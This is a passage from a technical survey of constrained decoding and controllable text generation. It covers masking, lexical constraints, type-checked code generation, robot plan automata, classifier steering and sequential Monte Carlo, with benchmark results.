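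Newer closed models mostly avoided the loss. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast did slightly better on average with a requested format than without one. But when the decoder enforced XML, GPT-5.4 nano's score on competition mathematics fell from 88.9% to 29.5%. The drop was only 2.7 points when the prompt requested XML without enforcement. Under enforcement, the model filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of solving the problems. It did not have this problem with JSON, so Lee and colleagues suspect that its training covered few formats other than JSON.

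### A proof that masking does no harm

Nguyen and colleagues argue that masking itself is harmless under a fair comparison, and that earlier studies mostly measured changes in the prompt and the expected format. Their theorem concerns the final answer, with the prompt, the expected format and the model's reasoning held fixed. Let P(Y) be the probability that the model writes the correct answer Y without masking, and let Z₁, Z₂ and so on be the total probability of the allowed tokens at each step towards Y. Under masking, the probability of the correct answer becomes

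P(Y) / (Z₁ · Z₂ · … · Z_T) ≥ P(Y).

The inequality holds because no Z can exceed 1. The theorem assumes that the correct answer satisfies the constraint. For a strict improvement, the mask must also remove at least one token that the model might have chosen on the way to the correct answer. Under the same conditions, if greedy decoding would have written the correct answer without the mask, it still does so with the mask, because each token it needs is allowed and remains the most likely.

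The theorem is compatible with the distortion described above. In the clinic's example, both first tokens are allowed, so Z₁ is 1 for either answer. Z₂ is 0.01 after "re" and 0.9 after "no". Dividing by these values raises "refer" from 0.9% to 90% and "no" from 9% to 10%. Both valid answers become more likely, as the theorem requires, because masking shifts the probability of invalid answers to them. If "no" is correct, masking improves accuracy by one percentage point, while true conditioning would have improved it by 82 points. The theorem compares masking only with unconstrained decoding, so another method could still be much better.

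The theorem also relies on a strict definition of accuracy. "Recommended" counts as wrong because it is not one of the permitted values, although a nurse would understand it. If the patient should have had the vaccine, masking would turn an answer that was right in substance into an unnecessary referral. The theorem also assumes that the reasoning is fixed, so it doesn't cover a case like GPT-5.4 nano, where the mask applied to the reasoning as well as the answer.

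Nguyen and colleagues distinguished constraints on format from constraints on which answers are valid in their experiments with open models. Enforcing the format alone often changed little, because many models already followed it. Restricting the answers helped more. The largest gain was 17.4 percentage points, for Llama 3 8B on the last-letter task with four names, where requiring exactly four letters raised its score from 53.6% to 71.0%. In one example, a model correctly identified the letters o, y, a and a but then wrote "oya", and the constraint restored the missing letter. Stronger models had less room to improve, and the same restriction raised Qwen3.5-27B from 94.7% to 95.7%.

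The researchers also constrained the reasoning itself by making models begin with "Let's think step by step". This usually helped, but it lowered Qwen3.5-4B's score on a mathematics competition by 6.6 points. Their theory doesn't predict in general whether such a constraint will help, since it can remove good reasoning as well as bad.

Their results still show much lower accuracy when the model reasons inside a format. On the four-name task, Llama 3 8B scored 2.0% when the decoder enforced a JSON record containing both reasoning and answer, and 71.0% when it reasoned freely first. The single-record prompt scored 0% without masking, but the strict scoring would have rejected even a correct record if free reasoning came before it. This comparison therefore can't separate the loss caused by the prompt from the loss caused by the mask.

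A format can also change the prompt through its field names. In *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding*, Le (2026) renamed a reasoning field from "steps" to an instruction to solve the problem step by step, without changing the structure that the decoder enforced. The new name raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on school mathematics from 81.3% to 89.1% but lowered Llama 3.2 3B's from 60.5% to 48.5%. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) likewise finds that one prompting technique can leave strong models unaffected and seriously harm weaker ones. It also cites a causal analysis that found no effect of output format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

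Overall, the evidence favours letting the model reason in ordinary text and constraining only the final answer. Anthropic's system does this when a model's thinking mode is on, because the grammar does not apply to the thinking. Reformatting the answer in a separate step roughly doubles the number of tokens. Nguyen and colleagues also tested a method in which the decoder switches on the constraint once the reasoning is finished, which added fewer than 15 tokens per answer.

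## Requiring and forbidding particular words

A schema can limit a field to "yes", "no" or "refer", but many outputs are free text. A lexical constraint requires or forbids particular words or phrases in that text. For example, if the clinic's software also writes a sentence of advice for each bottle of tablets, a constraint could require that sentence to contain the words "dose" and "water". Developers can put the constraint in a prompt or build it into the decoder, and a program can check the result either way.

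### Writing the rule as clauses

Lu, West and colleagues (2020), in *NeuroLogic Decoding*, write lexical constraints in a standard logical form. The smallest unit says that a word appears or that it doesn't. Units joined by "or" form a clause, and the text has to satisfy every clause. A weather forecast that must mention rain but not umbrellas could follow this rule:

(rain or rains) and not umbrella

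Suppose a rule requires a forecast to contain "rain" or "rains" and forbids "umbrella". "Expect rain by noon" passes. "Expect a wet afternoon" fails because it contains neither required word, and "Expect rain, so take an umbrella" fails because it contains "umbrella". The rule covers only the listed words, so a forecast that uses "raining" instead of "rain" fails and one that recommends a brolly can pass.

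The clause "rain or rains" is unsatisfied until either word appears, and then stays satisfied whatever follows. "Not umbrella" is satisfied from the start, but a single use of "umbrella" breaks it permanently.

### Why including a word is harder than excluding one

To exclude "umbrella", the decoder can mask the word's last token right after generating the others. There is usually another reasonable way to continue.

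If a text must include the word "dose", the decoder can keep postponing it, so a mask that only rules out impossible continuations allows almost everything until the text is about to end. The mask then prevents the text from ending without the word, or forces the word in when the token limit leaves just enough room for it.

*Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Kung and colleagues, 2024) compares two systems required to end a sentence with "in the park". Guidance, a masking library, produced a garbled fragment about a suspect, with "in the park" attached after a full stop. The paper's own system, Ctrl-G, produced "A man and a woman are walking in the park". Both outputs satisfy the rule, but only Ctrl-G took the required ending into account when generating the earlier words.

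### Searching for a place to put the word

Beam search keeps only the most probable partial texts, so it can discard one that has just used a required word, such as "dose", in favour of others without it. Hokamp and Liu (2017) prevent this in *Lexically Constrained Decoding for Sequence Generation Using Grid Beam Search* by keeping a separate beam for each number of required tokens a text can contain. If the required words are "dose" and "water", and each is one token, there are three beams, for texts with neither word, one or both.

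At each step, the decoder extends the texts in each beam with likely tokens. It also takes texts from the beam below and adds to each a required word that it lacks. If a required word or phrase has several tokens, the decoder adds them one at a time. The decoder can return a finished text only from the top beam. The table follows one successful sentence.

| Text so far | Still missing | Required words used |
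|---|---|---|
| Take each | dose, water | 0 |
| Take each dose | water | 1 |
| Take each dose with a | water | 1 |
| Take each dose with a glass of | water | 1 |
| Take each dose with a glass of water | none | 2 |

The decoder also tries each missing word at every other position, which produces texts such as "Take water" and "Take each water". Most of these are improbable, and the decoder soon drops them. It keeps "Take each dose" because it ranks that text only against others that contain exactly one of the required words. If the length limit leaves enough room, every finished text contains both words, so grid beam search enforces a hard constraint.

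The number of beams grows with the number of required tokens, which slows the search. Post and Vilar (2018), in *Fast Lexically Constrained Decoding with Dynamic Beam Allocation for Neural Machine Translation*, keep the total number of partial texts fixed and divide it among the groups at each step. Places that a group cannot fill go to other groups. With ten places, their system took about 0.6 seconds per sentence regardless of how many required words there were, roughly three times as long as an unconstrained search.

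Post and Vilar took most of their required words from human translations of the same sentences, and their decoder usually put them in sensible positions. But with only five places in the beam and four randomly chosen words to include, the translations were worse than unconstrained ones, even though they contained every required word. The decoder guarantees only that a required word appears, and when the researchers required "weak" in a sentence where it didn't fit the meaning, the decoder inserted it haphazardly.

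Grid beam search is also biased towards including the more probable required words first, an effect Papay and Klinger (2026) measured in *Making Grid Beam Search Less Greedy*. Suppose a text must contain both "water" and "dose". Texts that contain only "water" share a beam with texts that contain only "dose". If a "water" text has a probability of 0.4% and a "dose" text 0.1%, the search ranks the "water" text higher, even though it still has to fit in the rarer word. In this example, "water" has an average probability of 1% at each step and "dose" 0.1%. Multiplying each text's probability by that of its missing word reverses the ranking, giving 0.001% for the "dose" text and 0.0004% for the "water" text.

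Papay and Klinger's fair grid beam search ranks texts in this way. They tested it with Llama 3.1 8B on CommonGen, a collection of word sets that each suggest an everyday scene. The original method tended to put common words before rare ones, with a rank correlation of −0.28 between a word's frequency and its position. The fair version weakened the correlation to −0.06 and found more probable sentences.

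Keeping a beam for every combination of required words used so far avoids the unfair competition, but the number of combinations doubles with each required word, so five words need 32 beams instead of six. In a test with five random words and a small model, this method found the most probable texts but took 47 seconds for each, compared with 21 for grid beam search.

NeuroLogic groups texts by which clauses they have permanently satisfied, then fills a beam of fixed size by taking the best text from each group in turn. Texts containing "dose" and texts containing "water" can therefore both survive. NeuroLogic discards a text as soon as a banned word appears, but it only penalizes a text for lacking a required word, and it returns the best text it has found even if a required word is still missing. On CommonGen, it raised the share of required words that a fine-tuned GPT-2 included from 82.2%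 to 97.7%. For GPT-2 with no training on the task, the share rose from 8.3% to 96.0%.

### Estimating whether the word will still appear

Ctrl-G looks ahead without keeping a separate beam for each stage. It represents the rule as a finite-state machine (automaton). The machine for the tablet sentence has four states: neither word so far, only "dose", only "water", and both. Each new token either moves the machine to another state or leaves it in place, and the finished text is valid if the machine ends in the state for both words.

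The decoder then multiplies the model's probability for each token by c(v), the estimated chance that the rest of the text will satisfy the rule. Ordinary masking ignores c(v). Suppose the text must include "water" and so far reads "Take each dose with". The model gives "food" a probability of 50% and "a" 20%. The chance that "water" will appear later is 5% after "food" and 40% after "a". The products are 2.5% and 8%, so "a" becomes more than three times as likely as "food". A mask would leave "food" ahead, because "water" could still follow either token.

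Ctrl-G estimates these chances with a hidden Markov model, a much simpler text generator that is trained on samples from the language model. This model moves through hidden states. Each state depends only on the one before it, and each token depends only on the current state. This lets a program work backwards from the last token and add up the probability of all valid continuations without listing them. Poor estimates can make the text less natural, but they don't break the guarantee, because the estimate is zero for any token that would make the rule impossible to satisfy.

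Zhang and colleagues tested Ctrl-G on story writing with TULU2, a 7-billion-parameter model. Ctrl-G included the required phrases in every continuation of a story and every insertion into the middle of one. GPT-4, with the phrases in its prompt, included them in 56% of continuations and 60% of insertions. People who didn't know about the requirement rated GPT-4's continuations higher (4.44 out of 5, against 3.98 for Ctrl-G), but they rated Ctrl-G's insertions higher (3.56, against 3.33 for GPT-4).

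The comparison was somewhat unfavourable to prompting. For each test item, the researchers generated 128 texts with GPT-4 and kept the most probable one, whether or not it contained the required phrases. Discarding texts that lacked the phrases would probably have raised GPT-4's success rate a great deal, but the guarantee would then have come from a check after generation rather than from the prompt.

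Ctrl-G takes more computation when the automaton is larger. For words that may appear in any order, the automaton again needs a state for every combination, so ten one-token words need 1,024 states. The system also needs access to the model's next-token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide in full.

### Keyword control in a common test

Lorandi and Belz included keywords in the comparison described earlier. They used seven sets of four words, such as "router, Linux, keyboard, server", and asked each system to continue the same openings.

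| System | At least one keyword | All four keywords | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBART | 100% | 100% | 9.7 |
| Falcon 40B, no examples | 63.6% | 28.8% | 11.6 |
| Llama 2 70B, no examples | 89.8% | 27.6% | 13.2 |
| Falcon 40B, two examples | 77.1% | 27.0% | 11.8 |
| BOLT | 99.0% | 26.7% | 9.1 |
| Llama 2 70B, two examples | 62.5% | 17.7% | 11.3 |

CBART, a model fine-tuned for this task, revises a text by inserting and replacing words around the keywords. It always included every keyword, but its fluency score was well below that of Llama 2 prompted without examples. Part of this gap may come from the task itself. An opening about something unrelated doesn't lead naturally to "torpedo, headquarters, infantry, battlefield", and a system that leaves out the awkward words can write a smoother text. The fluency measure corrects for rare words but not for odd combinations of them.

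BOLT acts during decoding, yet it included all four keywords no more often than Llama 2 did with a prompt alone. It is a soft method, which adds adjustments to the token scores and tunes them to favour both the keywords and fluent text. (Lorandi and Belz ran BOLT on only the 35 general phrases, because the full set would have taken more than ten days.)

### Newer models and longer lists

Llama 2's 27.6% is a poor guide to newer models. In *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), GPT-4o, given a single instruction, included requested keywords 98% of the time and avoided forbidden ones 95% of the time. In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash avoided forbidden keywords 99.9% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 99.6%, but Llama 3.3 70B did so only 80.9% of the time.

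Small error rates add up over a long list of words, as they do over a long text. If a model has a 99% chance of including each required word, independently of the others, it will include all the words on a 500-word list less than 1% of the time.

*Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews IFScale, a 2025 benchmark that asks models for a business report containing up to 500 listed words. When all 500 were required, the best of 20 models included 68% of them. Reasoning models such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were almost perfect up to a certain number of listed words and then got worse quickly, while GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined steadily. When the list was long, most errors were words left out. With 150 to 200 listed words, the models missed those near the end of the list noticeably more often than those near the beginning.

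Newer models would probably do better on IFScale, but Eliav's tests with 80 rules showed that long lists are still hard for them. Mixed requests are difficult too. Kutomanov cites another 2025 benchmark, AdvancedIF, in which experts wrote dialogues with up to 20 criteria each. GPT-5 met all the criteria in 77.9% of the dialogues, as scored by a judge model.

Judge models can pass too many answers, however. In one experiment that Kutomanov reviews, models had to follow ten instructions at once. A judge passed 65.7% of the answers, while a program that checked the rules exactly passed only 21.3%. Developers who need particular words can avoid this problem by checking for them with a simple text search.

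Kutomanov also measured how many word rules one model could handle. Each rule told GPT-4o mini to replace one word with another in a meaningless text, so the rules didn't interact and a program could check every replacement. The model made at least 95% of the replacements correctly with up to about 37 rules. The limit fell to about 18 when the text was as dense as possible with words to replace. Difficulty therefore depends on how often the model has to apply the rules as well as how many there are.

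Prohibitions may be easier to follow than requirements for a prompted model as well as for a decoder. Kutomanov describes a 2026 experiment that combined rules about the form of an answer with a second task, such as solving arithmetic problems. Compliance with requirements that applied at the end of the answer fell by as much as 50%, while compliance with prohibitions hardly changed. Repeating the instruction at the end of the prompt often restored compliance to 90–100%.

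### Instructions that contradict each other

Long lists of requirements can also contain contradictions. *ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) took 100 requests with requirements about content, keywords, phrases, length, format and style, and added conflicting requirements. In one example, an email had to contain exactly five sentences and also at least ten.

When asked directly whether an instruction contained a conflict, the strongest models usually answered correctly. DeepSeek-R1 scored 91.5% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet 87.3% on a measure that combines precision and recall. When asked only to carry out the instruction, they seldom mentioned the conflict. With one or two conflicts in the instruction, GPT-4o answered without pointing them out 97.5% of the time. Claude 4.5 Sonnet mentioned them in 45% of its responses, usually by asking what the user wanted. Models that answered anyway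 tended to follow whichever conflicting requirement came last.

A prompt can change this behaviour. When He and colleagues told GPT-4o to check for conflicts and ask about them, it did so for 96% of the conflicting requests, but it also asked about conflicts in 40% of the requests that had none.

Software can check exactly whether word rules contradict each other before the model writes anything. If one rule requires "dose" and another forbids it, the combined automaton has no path to a valid final state, and the program can report an error. This check can't detect conflicts of meaning, such as when a rule requires "dose" but the prompt says the leaflet must not discuss medicines.

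### Listing banned words in the prompt

A prompt that bans a word normally has to name it, which puts the word into the context. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) tests this with 2,500 prompts that each call for a one-word answer, such as a question about the capital of France with "Paris" forbidden. When the models complied, the instruction greatly reduced the banned word's probability. When they failed, the probability fell much less or not at all, and sometimes rose.

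A list of banned words can still help a great deal, as Devadiga and Chopra (2026) found in *Making Large Language Models Speak Tulu*. Tulu, a southern Indian language, has over two million speakers but very little text online. Models asked to write it tend to use words from Kannada, a related language with far more training data. The researchers listed 50 common Kannada words in the prompt, each with the Tulu word to use instead, and measured how many answers contained any of the banned words.

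| Prompt | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request for Tulu | 75% | 80% | 82% |
| With grammar rules | 28% | 32% | 35% |
| With grammar rules and the banned list | 10% | 12% | 15% |
| Full prompt, including examples and a self-check | 5% | 7% | 6% |

Removing the list from the full prompt raised the rates to between 18% and 23%, so the list accounted for much of the improvement. The replacements may explain why naming the banned words did not backfire. A model told to avoid the Kannada word for "I" can use the Tulu word if the prompt supplies it, but a model asked to name the capital of France has no obvious alternative to "Paris".

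Banned words still appeared in at least one answer in 20. The test counted only the 50 listed words, so an answer full of other Kannada words would have passed. Three Tulu speakers gave the full system's answers an average of 4.4 out of 5 for vocabulary but only 3.6 for fluency. Devadiga and Chopra advise against using the system in education, law or healthcare.

They also tried enforcing the ban during decoding with Llama, but banned words still appeared in 12% of the answers, twice the rate with the full prompt. A correct mask on the same 50 words should have brought this to zero. The mask may have missed some of the ways tokens can spell a word. A decoding constraint is reliable only if it is implemented correctly, and a test like this one can reveal mistakes.

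### Why banning words does not ban a topic

In the game of Taboo, a player describes a word without using several closely related words, and the other players try to guess it. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) had two small open models play the game in Italian with 194 cards. They forbade the related words either in the prompt or in the decoder, and counted inflected forms as violations.

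When the prompt didn't list the forbidden words, Gemma 3 4B produced a valid description for 34.0% of the cards. Listing the words raised this to 91.2%, and masking them raised it to 98.5%. The other model, gpt-oss-20b, complied with the prompt 97.4% of the time when it reasoned before answering and 72.2% when it didn't.

Nearly all the remaining failures under masking occurred because the model used the target word itself, which the researchers had neither masked nor told it to avoid. As a result, masking succeeded 92.3% of the time for gpt-oss-20b with reasoning, less often than the prompt did.

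The descriptions also continued to convey their subject. Candussio and colleagues had the same two models guess the target from each description and checked whether it was among their ten most likely answers. Their success rates were below 25%, but about the same whether or not the description had avoided the forbidden words. Gemma guessed correctly from its own descriptions more often when the decoder had enforced the ban (17.0%) than when the prompt had (11.3%). Blocking the obvious words may have pushed the model towards more precise paraphrases.

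The clinic would have the same difficulty if it tried to keep insurance out of its vaccine leaflet by banning "premium" and "deductible". The model could still give advice about deductibles by writing "the amount you pay each year before your plan contributes". Adding "pay" and "plan" to the list would block that wording, but it would also block "You won't have to pay for the vaccine" and "Plan to rest afterwards if you feel tired". A longer list blocks more paraphrases but excludes more legitimate sentences, because the same word can be used to write about many subjects.

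## Constraints on meaning

Banning "premium" and "deductible" could not keep insurance out of the clinic's leaflet, because a model can discuss the subject in other words. A semantic constraint applies to what the text means. Researchers use the term for two very different kinds of rule. Some concern formal properties that a program can check, such as whether code uses text where it needs a number, or whether a robot's plan puts a plate into a closed dishwasher. Others concern properties that only a person or a trained model can judge, such as whether a leaflet is accurate, reassuring or medically appropriate. A decoder can guarantee a formal property, but it has only an estimate of a judged one, so any guarantee applies only to that estimate.

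### Completing a partial program

The grammars that enforce JSON can make a program's brackets match, but they can't express type safety, the requirement that a program use each value only in ways its type allows. Nagy and colleagues built ChopChop to enforce rules like this while the model writes.

Checking a partial program is harder than checking a finished one because the decoder has to account for every way the fragment could continue. The fragment "1 + myString" adds a number to a piece of text, which many type systems forbid. But the model may write ".length" next, which would make the second value a number.

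Nagy and colleagues illustrate this with a request for a sum of odd integers whose total is even. Suppose the model has written "1+2", and its two most likely next tokens are "+" and "2". For each candidate, ChopChop takes four steps:

1. It works out how the text could divide into symbols. The last digit might be a complete number or the start of a longer one.
2. It describes every program that could follow. There are infinitely many, but a short description that refers to itself can cover them all, much as "a sum is an integer, or a sum plus an integer" does.
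3. It applies pruners, which are functions that the user writes to remove programs that break the rules. Here one pruner removes programs with even integers, and the other removes programs with odd totals.
4. It checks whether any program is left.

If a decoder must avoid even integers and has generated "1+2" so far, it blocks "+" as the next token because that would complete the number 2. It allows another "2" because the number could still end up odd, as in 1+221.

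ChopChop's type pruner is complete but not sound. It keeps every well-typed program but may also keep fragments that have no valid completion, so the model can reach a dead end and return nothing.

Nagy and colleagues tested three code models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, each at five temperatures. In one task, the models rewrote ten short programs in a small invented language as equivalent programs. In the other, they solved 72 small problems in TypeScript, a common web programming language. The table combines the results for all models and temperatures. For the rewriting task, it uses the prompt version that asked for markers around the code.

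| Decoding | Equivalent program returned | TypeScript compiled |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 17% | 72% |
| Grammar only | 26% | 60% |
| Grammar and semantic constraint | 83% | 86% |

Constraining output with a grammar alone helped little on the rewriting task. In one run, CodeLlama-7B wrote an English sentence announcing a refactored program, and the grammar accepted it as a series of function calls. ChopChop blocks such sentences because their words are undefined variables, which no equivalent program could contain.

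On TypeScript, grammar alone made the results worse. The researchers' grammar covered only part of the language, so it blocked some code that would have compiled. An earlier type-checking decoder with wider coverage produced code that compiled in 96% of runs. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) treats this as a general risk and argues that a constraint does harm when the programs a model is likely to write, the programs the user wants and the programs the decoder permits do not match.

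Neither of ChopChop's guarantees means the code is correct. A program counts as equivalent only if a supplied list of arithmetic rules can turn it into the original. For TypeScript, success means only that the code compiles. One problem asks for the next perfect square after a given number, and a function that always returned 4 would count as a success.

The type checks also made generation take two to three times as long. On the researchers' hardware, CodeLlama-13B needed 81 milliseconds per token without a constraint, and the checks added 107 to 173 milliseconds. Sometimes the model also starts a program it can't finish. For example, it might declare a variable constant and later generate code that changes it. ChopChop blocks the change, and the model then tends to fill the remaining space with blank lines or comments.

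Other safety rules depend on the values that variables hold when a program runs. In C, "16 / num" is safe only if "num" is not zero. *AGDECODE* (Maghera, Arya and colleagues, 2026) translates the partial program into logical conditions and sends them to an external solver. When the solver can't reach an answer, the system can either reject the token, which is safe but may exclude good code, or continue and postpone the decision until the model has written more.

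Satisfying more rules does not always lead to more right answers, because a well-formed program can still answer a different question from the one asked. In *Projectional Decoding*, Chen, Hernández López and Babikian (2026) had Qwen3 models turn questions about a scene into small programs that compute the answers. With the 14-billion-parameter model, adding rules about types and structure to a grammar raised the share of programs that satisfied those rules from 58% to 73%. (It did not reach 100% because their decoder couldn't backtrack from dead ends.) The share of right answers rose only from 36.7% to 37.3%. With the 4-billion-parameter model, the share of right answers rose more, from 28% to 36%.

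### Plans that a robot can carry out

Before a household robot can put a dish in the dishwasher, it must be holding the dish and the dishwasher must be open. A language model can write a plan in valid JSON that omits the step of opening the door. *Meta-Ctrl* (Yidou-Weng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) prevents such omissions by extending Ctrl-G, which represents a rule as an automaton and multiplies each token's probability by the estimated chance that the finished text will satisfy the rule.

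A single automaton for both the format and the plan would have to track the position in the JSON and the state of the room together. It would need a state for every combination of the two, which for a typical task means 350 million states and 107 terabytes of memory.

Meta-Ctrl uses two automata instead. One reads tokens and tracks the format. The other reads whole actions, such as OPEN(dishwasher), and tracks what the robot is holding, which doors are open and which goals it has met. After each candidate token, the system considers every action a that the text could be turning into and calculates

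P(all rules hold) = Σ P(a) · P(format | a) · P(plan | a)

Here P(a) is the probability that the current text becomes action a. The other two factors are the probabilities, given action a, that the finished text will have a valid format and that it will have a valid plan. While the dishwasher is closed, P(plan | a) is zero for putting a dish inside, so a token that can lead only to that action gets a probability of zero. Splitting the rules introduces no error of its own, because each sequence of actions corresponds to exactly one string of tokens. The numbers of states now add instead of multiplying, so the same task needs 57,000 states and 1.6 gigabytes.

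The researchers tested Llama 3 8B on two simulated households, VirtualHome and BEHAVIOR. The table shows how many plans ran to the end and how many achieved their goal.

| Method | VirtualHome: ran | VirtualHome: goal achieved | BEHAVIOR: ran | BEHAVIOR: goal achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 23.6% | 21.3% | 16% | 10% |
| Format only, by masking | 97.3% | 1.4% | 20% | 12% |
| Search through the rules, no language model | 93.1% | 83.8% | 77% | 31% |
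| Meta-Ctrl | 97.7% | 90.4% | 89% | 34% |

When only the format was enforced, nearly every VirtualHome plan ran, but almost none achieved its goal. The model had shifted towards the shortest well-formed plans, which ran without errors because they did so little. A simple search that used the plan rules and no language model achieved the goal in 83.8% of the tasks, so most of the knowledge needed for VirtualHome came from the rules. The language model added the common sense to choose a sensible object or order where the rules allowed several.

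With Meta-Ctrl, this small model outperformed every system on the VirtualHome leaderboard, where the best had reached 78.4%. On BEHAVIOR it remained far behind o1-preview, a 2024 reasoning model that achieved the goal in 81% of tasks. The researchers could encode 82% of the preconditions from VirtualHome's prompts alone, because those prompts describe the state of each object, but only 24% from BEHAVIOR's. They filled in others from BEHAVIOR's published catalogue of objects and a few general rules.

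Those added rules were sometimes wrong, rejecting 17% of the benchmark's own reference plans. When the rules make a task impossible, Meta-Ctrl enforces only the format, and the guarantee about the plan no longer holds.

In tests with a real robot arm, covering three tasks with 20 attempts each, all 60 of Meta-Ctrl's plans were valid, compared with 3 of 60 from the unconstrained model. The arm completed 51 of the 60 attempts, and the other nine failed because of a misidentified object or a bad grasp. The automaton starts from the camera system's reading of the table, so if that reading is wrong, a plan can obey every rule and still not fit the actual scene.

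### Steering with a classifier

Nobody can write an automaton for "reassuring". A classifier can learn to estimate it from examples, however, and a decoder can use the estimate to adjust the probability of each token:

q(v) = p(v) · P(a | v) / Σ p(u) · P(a | u)

Here p(v) is the model's probability for token v, and P(a | v) is the classifier's probability that the text will have attribute a if v comes next. The sum runs over every candidate token u. Suppose a leaflet so far reads "Side effects can be", and the candidates for the next token are "serious" and "mild".

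| Next token | Model | Classifier: text will be reassuring | Product | After reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| serious | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| mild | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.75 |

The products add up to 0.48, and dividing each by this total gives the last column. "Mild" is now three times as likely as "serious", whatever the medicine's side effects really are.

This is Bayes' theorem, so a perfect classifier would give exactly the model's distribution over reassuring texts. Ctrl-G uses the same product, but a classifier, unlike Ctrl-G, hardly ever outputs exactly zero, so reweighting by a classifier is soft control.

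The classifier also has to predict from the opening words whether the finished text will have the attribute. *Toward Beginner-Friendly LLMs for Language Learning* (2025) describes this version of the rule, which comes from the 2021 method FUDGE, and points out that a standard classifier isn't sufficient.

*Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) introduced PPLM, a different method of targeting the same product. At each step, PPLM calculates which small changes to the model's internal activations would raise the classifier's probability, and applies them. It usually repeats this three to ten times before recomputing the next-token probabilities. The classifier can be as simple as a list of words or a single layer with about 1,000 trained values.

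Dathathri and colleagues warn that, on its own, this pushes the text towards nonsense that fools the classifier. PPLM therefore also keeps the probabilities close to those of the original model. This keeps the text fluent but does not make it accurate. In a passage beginning "The potato" and steered towards a negative tone, the model wrote that potatoes "can even kill you". A version steered towards science referred to recent reports of harmful effects and to researchers at Johns Hopkins University. Both passages have the requested attribute, but PPLM does not check whether the reports exist.

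*GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) scores the candidates with much less computation. An ordinary classifier would have to process the text once for each of 20,000 or more possible next tokens. GeDi runs a small language model twice, once with a code for the wanted attribute and once with a code for its opposite, and compares the two probabilities for each token. A token that is more likely with the wanted code counts as evidence for the attribute. If the small model learned from film reviews, both runs make "cinematic" more likely, so the bias towards film vocabulary cancels out.

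GeDi also raises the classifier's probability to a power greater than 1. A power of 2 would lift "mild" in the example from 75% to 93%. GeDi then discards some of the lowest-scoring tokens, so part of its control is a mask based on an estimate. Generating a token took GPT-2 XL 0.060 seconds on its own, 0.095 with GeDi and 3.116 with PPLM. GeDi outscored prompted models on news labels in Lorandi and Belz's comparison.

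Developers still use this approach for attributes that are hard to define. *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait* (2026) uses FUDGE-style reweighting to lower the probability of tokens that raise a clickbait model's score. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, describes later versions that score the toxicity of individual tokens or replace the classifier with a reward model, which is trained to rate text.

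### A topic with an exception

Some requests fall between formal and judged properties. For example, a person might want text about British citizens with no mention of politicians. Whether someone is a politician is a question of fact, and one can often check it in a database for well-known people.

In *Controllable Text Generation with Language Constraints*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) built COGNAC, a benchmark of requests to write about a topic while avoiding a category. Each request contains the topic, three examples and the excluded category. The categories come from WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning, and Wikidata, a database of facts about people and things. When asked to write about British citizens other than politicians, GPT-3 wrote about Viscount Melbourne, a prime minister.

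A program scored each output by searching it for names on the databases' lists. An output passed if it mentioned something on the topic's list and nothing on the excluded list.

| Model | WordNet requests passed | Wikidata requests passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 12.0% | 18.4% |
| GPT-3 | 22.4% | 20.2% |
| GPT-2 XL with CognacGen | 32.4% | 31.8% |
| InstructGPT | 49.0% | 41.9% |

In CognacGen, the researchers' own method, the model first lists examples of the topic and of the excluded category. The method then raises the scores of the topic words and lowers those of the excluded ones. With it, a model with 1.5 billion parameters outperformed GPT-3, which has 175 billion. InstructGPT, which was trained to follow instructions, did better still with a prompt alone, more than doubling GPT-3's scores. Current models have had far more of this training, so they should do much better than any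 in the table.

When the researchers replaced the model's own lists with those from the database, the share of Wikidata texts that mentioned the excluded category fell from 14.2% to 0.4%. With a complete list, the decoder could avoid the category almost perfectly. But the scoring program used the same database, so both it and the decoder would have missed any politician the database left out.

### Combining exact rules with estimates

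A developer may want a valid JSON record that also has the right tone. One way to combine the two is sequential Monte Carlo, a sampling method that Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, applied to language models because they judged prompts alone too unreliable. Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, developed it further. They write the probability they want each text x to have as

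g(x) = p(x) · φ₁(x) · φ₂(x) · … / Z

where p is the model's own probability, each φ is a score, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. An exact rule scores 1 for a text that obeys it and 0 for a text that breaks it. An estimate can take any value from zero upwards.

The decoder develops several partial texts at once. It extends each with a token that the mask allows, then multiplies the text's weight by the total probability of all the allowed tokens and by any change in the slower scores that the mask could not include. It then draws a new set of texts in proportion to their weights, which copies promising texts and drops weak ones.

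The clinic's answer field shows how this corrects the distortion from masking. Masking alone produced "refer" 90% of the time, so out of ten partial answers, about nine would be "re" and one would be "no". At the next step, the allowed tokens hold 1% of the probability after "re" and 90% after "no". The nine "re" answers therefore have a combined weight of 9 × 0.01 = 0.09, and the single "no" has a weight of 0.9. This gives "refer" 9% of the total weight, the same share as under true conditioning.

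An estimated score changes the weights in the same way. Suppose a judge model rates how appropriate each answer is for this patient and gives "refer" 0.8 and "no" 0.4. Their weights become 0.072 and 0.36, and the share of "refer" rises to 17%. The mask still limits answers to the three permitted values, and the judge's scores change only how often each appears.

Loula and colleagues tested the method with ten partial texts at a time. It raised accuracy from 6% to 42% at stating a robot's goal in a formal language, from 21% to 41% at data science problems in Python, and from 53% to 62% at writing database queries. Much of the improvement came from checks too slow to run on every possible token. The Python check, for example, ran the partial program on a test case and looked for errors, which gave the decoder information the model alone did not have. These checks rarely added more than about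 30 milliseconds per token, but the model had to generate ten texts to get one.

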